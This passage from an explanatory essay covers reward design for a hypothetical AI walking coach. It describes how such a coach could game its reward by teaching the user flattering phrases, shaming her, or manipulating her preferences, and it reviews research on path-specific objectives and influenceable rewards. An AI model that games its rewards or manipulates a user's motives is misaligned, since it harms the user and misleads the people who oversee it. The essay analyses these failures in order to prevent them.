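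| Memory for who proposed a goal | Whether Ruth knows which plans came from the coach | Keep reminding her who suggested what | A log of every proposal and a surprise memory test |
| Reports to an independent party after a delay | What Ruth tells a stranger about her reasons months later | Teach her an account of herself that she still repeats by then | Interviewers' time and a long wait |
| Ratings by people who know her | Effort, moods and complaints that show at home | Get her to talk about her walks more | A second person's consent, and some of Ruth's privacy |
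| Ratings of the coach's conduct | Whether its replies give reasons, acknowledge feelings and offer choice | Use the right phrases without giving any real choice | Little if a language model does the rating, much more for trained people |

The memory test would catch a coach that lets Ruth believe its plans were hers, an error called self-infiltration, but it could miss a plan she follows out of guilt. She may remember that the coach proposed the walk before breakfast and still take it because she would feel guilty otherwise. Rewarding the coach when Ruth remembers accurately would do little harm, since reminding her who suggested what is honest. The main risk is that the coach would stop making suggestions.

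An interviewer with no link to the company gives Ruth less reason to flatter the coach, and a delay gives her time to forget borrowed phrases. *RLHS* (2025) applies a similar idea to training language models. Users, real or simulated, act on a model's advice, for instance by buying a product, and rate the model only after learning how the purchase turned out. *RLHS* argues that on-the-spot ratings give a chatbot an incentive to manipulate what people expect. The delay would help less in Ruth's case, because a buyer can check the product against what she needed, but after six months Ruth knows only whether she is still walking, which doesn't tell her why.

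Ruth's sister can see whether Ruth goes out in the rain and whether she grumbles about it, but guilt is harder to see. In Ryan and Connell's research, parents' reports that their children were motivated correlated with introjected reasons as well as identified ones. A coach could also raise the sister's rating by encouraging Ruth to tell her about every walk, which would give Ruth one more person who might ask whether she had walked.

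Ratings of conduct measure whether the coach gives the same three kinds of support that led people to continue a dull task in the 1994 experiment. A developer can get these ratings seconds after each reply, and no other signal here is fast enough to train a coach one reply at a time.

### Why a correlation can't reward a conversation

The developer measures the agreement between report and behaviour as a correlation across users. For each user, the developer calculates how many standard deviations the questionnaire score and the walking time are above or below the group average, then multiplies the two numbers. The correlation is the average of these products. If Ruth is one standard deviation above average on both, her product is +1. A man who is one standard deviation below average on both, because he sees no point in walking and stays at home, also has a product of +1.

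A coach rewarded for each user's product would therefore get as much reward for that man as for Ruth. Her product would also change whenever other users' answers did, even if she said and did the same things. The developer could instead calculate a correlation for Ruth alone, from eight weeks of ratings and walking totals. But with eight points, chance alone produces correlations anywhere between about −0.7 and +0.7, and a user whose walking and reasons stayed steady would have almost no variation to correlate.

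The correlation is more useful as a check on a whole coaching policy, but it doesn't change if a coach's way of talking adds four points to every user's score. So the developer should also compare coached users with people who have the app but no coach. Suppose that among uncoached users, each extra point on the index goes with three more minutes of walking a week, and that coached users score six points higher on average. If both groups' answers mean the same thing, coached users should walk about 18 minutes more a week. If their watches record only three more minutes, the answers have probably changed more than the motives.

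That gap is a warning sign, but it isn't conclusive. Ruth might feel less pressure and walk as much as before, which is progress according to the theory. The correlation can also fall even if every answer is accurate. If a coach helps nearly everyone reach a score close to 18, the scores hardly differ, and the small differences between them will predict very little.

### Combining signals in the reward

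The developer can combine several of these signals in the reward, keep some out of training and use them only as checks, or reward the coach's conduct and leave Ruth's motives out of the objective.

None of the signals in the table is safe to reward, but a longer list can still help. The signals differ in how much effort it takes to move them without the motive, and that difference affects what the coach learns in training. The next table extends the earlier example of a coach with a limited amount of effort. It shows the reward for one unit of effort spent in each of three ways. The figures are invented, and both signals are on comparable scales.

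| Reward | Helping Ruth find her own reasons | Teaching her phrases | Shaming her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | 0.2 | **0.5** | −0.2 |
| Walking after withdrawal | 0.2 | 0 | **0.3** |
| Questionnaire + walking | 0.4 | **0.5** | 0.1 |
| Questionnaire + 2 × walking | **0.6** | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The coach teaches Ruth phrases if it is rewarded only on her questionnaire answers, and shames her if it is rewarded only on her walking. If the score combines both and gives walking twice the weight, the coach does best by helping her find her own reasons to walk, because phrases don't get her walking and she reports the shame on the questionnaire.

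This result is fragile. With equal weights, the coach goes back to teaching phrases, and the developer can't work out the right weights without the figures in the table, which nobody has measured. If the coach could shame Ruth without her reporting it, shaming would also earn 0.6. Adding a second self-report, such as an interview, could increase the reward for teaching phrases, because Ruth might repeat in the interview a phrase that raises her questionnaire score.

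*When Clients Stop Following* (2026) trains a counselling model on a combined reward with this weakness. The model earns up to 1 point when the client's emotional state improves and 0.5 for moving forward through the stages of counselling, and it loses points for straying from the process. Moving forward earns more when the client's mood is good, so cheering the client up raises the reward for both mood and progress.

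Long, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Agent Co-Training for Health Coaching via Implicit Adversarial Preference Optimization*, trained a health coach on three ratings of its replies without choosing weights for them. They taught the coach to prefer one reply to another only if the first was at least as good on all three ratings and better on at least one. Adding the ratings would favour a reply rated 5, 5 and 2 over one rated 4, 4 and 3, but their rule favours neither, and the training ignores the pair. This stops the coach from making up for a low rating on one scale with a high rating on another, though it doesn't prevent a trick that raises all three.

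### Keeping some measures out of training

A held-out measure is one that the developer uses to check a coach but never to train it. Walking after withdrawal suits this role because it takes too long to measure for use in training anyway. The coach never receives a reward for it, so training does not directly push the coach to distort it.

But if the developer tests 20 coaches and keeps the one whose users walk most, she is using the held-out measure to select. Suppose all 20 are equally good, each has 100 users, and weekly walking time has a standard deviation of 90 minutes. Each coach's average then has a standard error of 90 / √100 = 9 minutes, and the coach with the highest average will look better than it is.

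| Equally good coaches compared | Expected lead of the best over the true average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 minutes |
| 5 | 10 minutes |
| 20 | 17 minutes |
| 100 | 23 minutes |

The developer can easily fix this part of the problem by testing the winner again on new users, where the false lead disappears on average.

Testing on new users doesn't help when coaches really differ in something other than motives. Suppose the 20 coaches differ in how much walking they produce through conviction and, independently, through guilt, each with a standard deviation of five minutes a week. Suppose also that there are enough users to ignore chance. The best coach will be about 13 minutes above average, half from conviction and half from guilt. The developer makes 20 variants of that coach, keeps the best, and repeats this until she has selected five times in all. Her final coach produces about 66 more minutes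 of walking a week than the original average, 33 of them from guilt. Testing on any number of new users would confirm the 66 minutes, because people really are walking more.

The worry is therefore justified, but repeated selection makes a measure unreliable more slowly than training does. Five rounds of selection involve five choices and, at 34 weeks a round, would take more than three years. Training adjusts the coach after every batch of conversations and can reinforce tricks too small for the developer to notice. She can keep the measure reliable for longer by using it only to reject coaches that do worse than the app alone, and by keeping another measure, such as independent interviews, to consult once at the end. If a bad result there leads her to adjust the coach, she needs yet another measure for the next check.

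Published studies of counselling models vary in how well they separate training from evaluation. Long and colleagues used the same judge, GPT-5.4-mini with the same rubric, to train their coach and to score the final results. They also chose the version from the twelfth round of training because it scored highest with one simulated client, then included that client in the main comparison. This choice can't explain much of the improvement, because the score with that client rose from 2.80 to 4.25 over training, while picking the best of 13 equally good versions with a standard error of 0.1 would add less than 0.2. The shared judge is a bigger concern, because a coach that had learned the judge's quirks would also score well. However, a trained practitioner who ranked pairs of replies without knowing the judge's verdicts mostly agreed with the judge.

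*Rolling With Resistance*, which trained counsellors against confrontation, was stricter. It used models from three unrelated families to write the artificial replies, label the training data and judge the results. When the researchers relabelled the data for one model with a different judge and rearranged the roles, the results were almost the same. The model won 41% of comparisons on goal persistence instead of 40%, and 58% on attunement instead of 61%. The loss of persistence was therefore unlikely to be due to one judge's bias. Separate judges can still make the same mistakes, though, and neither study had clients who could be followed after the conversation.

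### Rewarding the coach's conduct

Two evaluations already rate how well AI systems support autonomy. *LifeSide* (2026), a test for digital companions, rates whether a reply preserves the user's right to choose, and warns against systems that give too many directions, make decisions for the user or encourage dependence. *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to rate conversations between AI advisers and simulated people seeking help, with separate scores for supporting and frustrating the needs in self-determination theory. DeepSeek-V3.2 supported autonomy most and frustrated it least, while Mistral-Medium came last on both. Neither evaluation shows what happens when a developer trains a model on the rating.

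Long and colleagues trained a coach on ratings of its conduct. Their judge scores each reply from 1 to 5 for empathy, cultivating change talk and softening sustain talk, three scales from the treatment-integrity code. At chosen points the coach writes three alternative replies, the simulated client gives three answers to each, and both repeat the process, so one conversation branches into 81. They also train the simulated client to give answers that make the coach do badly.

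The table shows results averaged over four kinds of difficult simulated client. It also gives the share of sentences that go against motivational interviewing, such as those that give unrequested advice or argue for change.

| Coach | Average rating | Sentences against the method |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, trained only to imitate example sessions | 2.77 | 25.5% |
| GPT-5.5 with coaching instructions | 3.73 | 11.6% |
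| GPT-5.5 with the judge's rubric added | 3.99 | 12.5% |
| Long and colleagues' coach | 4.24 | 0.3% |

Practicing against a client that kept getting harder mattered a great deal. When the researchers left the client unchanged, the coach stopped improving at about 3.1 with the hardest client, because the ratings of its alternative replies were too similar for training to favor any of them.

These results show that a developer can train conduct with today's methods. They don't show that better conduct changes motives, and the 1994 experiment is old evidence from a very different task. *Scaffolded Vulnerability* (2026), in which a chatbot helped couples tell each other about themselves, is less encouraging. Prompts designed to support people's psychological needs had no significant overall effect on autonomous motivation. Participants averaged 5.91 out of 7 before they began, which left little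 room for a rise, and Ruth would start much lower. Controlled motivation fell in every condition. A developer who compared only the scores before and after, which is how the coach's reward is calculated, would have credited the chatbot with that fall whichever prompts it used.

Conduct is also hard to define. In *Rolling With Resistance*, two judge models at first agreed poorly on whether a reply kept the goal in view, with an agreement score of 0.33, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Agreement rose to 0.60 once the judge had to quote the words that kept the goal in view. A single scale can also favour bad counselling. Human counsellors in sessions that experts considered poor kept pushing, so they scored slightly higher on persistence than those in good sessions, but they scored far lower on attunement. Penalizing the pushing, however, also reduced persistence. Penalizing confrontation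 and capitulation equally didn't clearly solve this, since the trained model still won only 42% of comparisons on persistence.

A reward for conduct can also depend on Ruth. Long and colleagues credit each reply with its own rating plus a discounted share of later ratings, because a good question may make the next reply easier. The ratings depend heavily on the client. GPT-5.5 with the rubric averaged 3.33 with the hardest client and 4.69 with one who was only ambivalent. A coach could therefore raise its future ratings by making the client easier to talk to, either by resolving her doubts or by discouraging her from mentioning them. To remove that incentive, the developer has to change how she calculates the reward.

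### Path-specific objectives

An AI system has an incentive to control anything through which it can influence its reward. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) calls this an instrumental control incentive. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a training method that removes the incentive for selected parts of the world, which it calls delicate. A delicate state is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence. The paper's example is a person's political beliefs, and Ruth's motives seem to qualify too.

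Suppose the developer rewards the coach for the number of planned walks Ruth takes in a week. That depends on how many walks fit her week, F, and on how willing she is to go, W, expressed as the chance that she takes a walk that fits. The method then has four steps:

1. The developer draws the paths from the coach's messages to the reward. Messages can change F, through better planning, and W, through shame or through reasons Ruth accepts.
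2. She marks W as delicate.
3. She chooses a default, such as the app's standard weekly plan, and estimates how willing Ruth would be with that.
4. She calculates the reward from the F that the coach really produced and the W that Ruth would have had under the default.

If a stands for what the coach did and ā for the default, the two rewards are

ordinary reward = F(a) × W(a)

path-specific reward = F(a) × W(ā)

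| What the coach does | Walks that fit her week | Willingness | Ordinary reward | Path-specific reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends the standard plan | 3 | 50% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Plans better | 5 | 50% | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Shames her | 3 | 80% | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| Plans better and shames her | 5 | 80% | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Helps her find her own reasons | 3 | 80% | 2.4 | 1.5 |

The path-specific reward gives the coach no credit for shaming Ruth or for helping her find her own reasons, because both work through W. It protects Ruth's motives from the coach, but the developer has to give up any reward for internalization. The developer can only hope that internalization comes as a side effect of good planning and decent conduct, and check with a held-out measure whether it does.

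She could try to keep the reward for internalization by marking only Ruth's way of answering as delicate. The reward would then be the motive change in the earlier formula, r₀(m₈) − r₀(m₀). This is the right quantity, but nobody can observe how Ruth would now score if she still answered as she did on the first day. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that, without further assumptions, experiments generally can't determine path-specific effects that unfold over several steps, and that psychological states are hard to observe. A simulation can compute the motive change, but only for a simulated Ruth whose motives the developer has made up. This version would also once again reward the coach for using guilt to get Ruth walking, to the extent that the questionnaire misses the guilt.

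Estimating W(ā) is easier, and Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to do it. The developer can simulate Ruth with a trustworthy default coach, apply a rule about how willingness usually changes (such as a slow decline after the first fortnight), or keep willingness at its first-day value. The estimate must not depend on what the real coach does, because that would restore the incentive.

They tested the method in two small simulations. In one, an agent wants to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts, but a person blocks the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river, takes the short path and earns 10 points. When the person's position is marked as delicate, the agent takes the long path and earns 1 point. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short path. Likewise, a coach of this kind would plan more walks for Ruth if she became keen by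 herself, but it wouldn't try to make her keen.

The other simulation recommended articles to users whose tastes shifted towards whatever they saw. Farquhar and colleagues marked the tastes as delicate. All three kinds of estimate reduced the drift compared with ordinary training, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. But tastes still drifted, to some extent even when the recommendations were random. Removing an incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate state is stable, meaning that accidental side effects are unlikely to do harm. Ruth's answers are probably not stable, since a few adverbs were enough to change how students described their own religiousness. Eight weeks of talk about walking could change how she answers even if the coach gained nothing from the change.

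### Which Ruth should judge the coach

Under a path-specific objective, the coach shouldn't aim to change Ruth's motives, but Ruth may want them to change. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this difficulty with a model in which the AI system can alter the person's own standards. Instead of the one fixed reward function of standard reinforcement learning, their model has one for each state of mind the person could reach, and the system's actions can move her between them. Ruth may then find the same walk a nuisance on the first day and a pleasure after eight weeks.

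Suppose Ruth could be reluctant or keen, and would stay reluctant unless a coach pushed her hard. The figures, again invented, are her overall ratings of three options in each state of mind.

| Option | State of mind it leads to | Judged by reluctant Ruth | Judged by keen Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coach | Reluctant | 0 | 0 |
| A coach that helps her plan | Reluctant | 1 | 2 |
| A coach that pushes her every day | Keen | −2 | 5 |

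If we go by Ruth's final judgement, the pushy coach wins with 5, because it has changed her into someone who approves of it. Carroll and colleagues regard this objective as a licence to influence people, and they consider it similar to the usual way of training language models on human ratings. If we go by her first-day judgement, the planning coach wins, but that rule can lock people into views they would have outgrown. In one of the paper's examples, a therapy chatbot keeps encouraging the unhealthy thoughts that a client endorsed at the start.

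Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives and find a flaw in each. They group the method of Farquhar and colleagues with objectives that judge a system by the preferences people would have had without it. They think this approach abandons the goal of helping people improve their preferences, and may not even prevent bad influence. In an example they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his present ambition will make him a poet and so change his preferences for the worse.

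Waiting longer before measuring does not remove the problem either. A longer period can expose the harm done by bad influence, as when readers lose trust in a site that shows them clickbait. But it also gives a system more opportunity to manipulate people and more time to be rewarded for having influenced them. Moving Ruth's last questionnaire from week 8 to week 34 could therefore help or harm, depending on whether the coach's influence wears off.

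Under the most cautious of the eight objectives, a system is acceptable only if it is at least as good as no system by every standard the person could come to hold. In the table, the planning coach passes and the pushy one fails. But if reluctant Ruth disliked even being helped to plan, the only acceptable option would be no coach. Carroll and colleagues concede that this will happen in many settings. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), which builds on their framework, likewise concludes that the right behaviour is undetermined until someone decides which of a person's changing preferences count.

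The developer of a health coach could reasonably ask Ruth on the first day how she wants to change. She might say that she doesn't want to walk, would like to become someone who does, and won't put up with being shamed into it. Carroll and colleagues note that their model can't directly express this kind of preference, about how one's preferences should change, because each reward function scores what happens and not the change from one state of mind to another. A developer can still ask for it before the coaching starts and turn it into rules about conduct that a rater can check.
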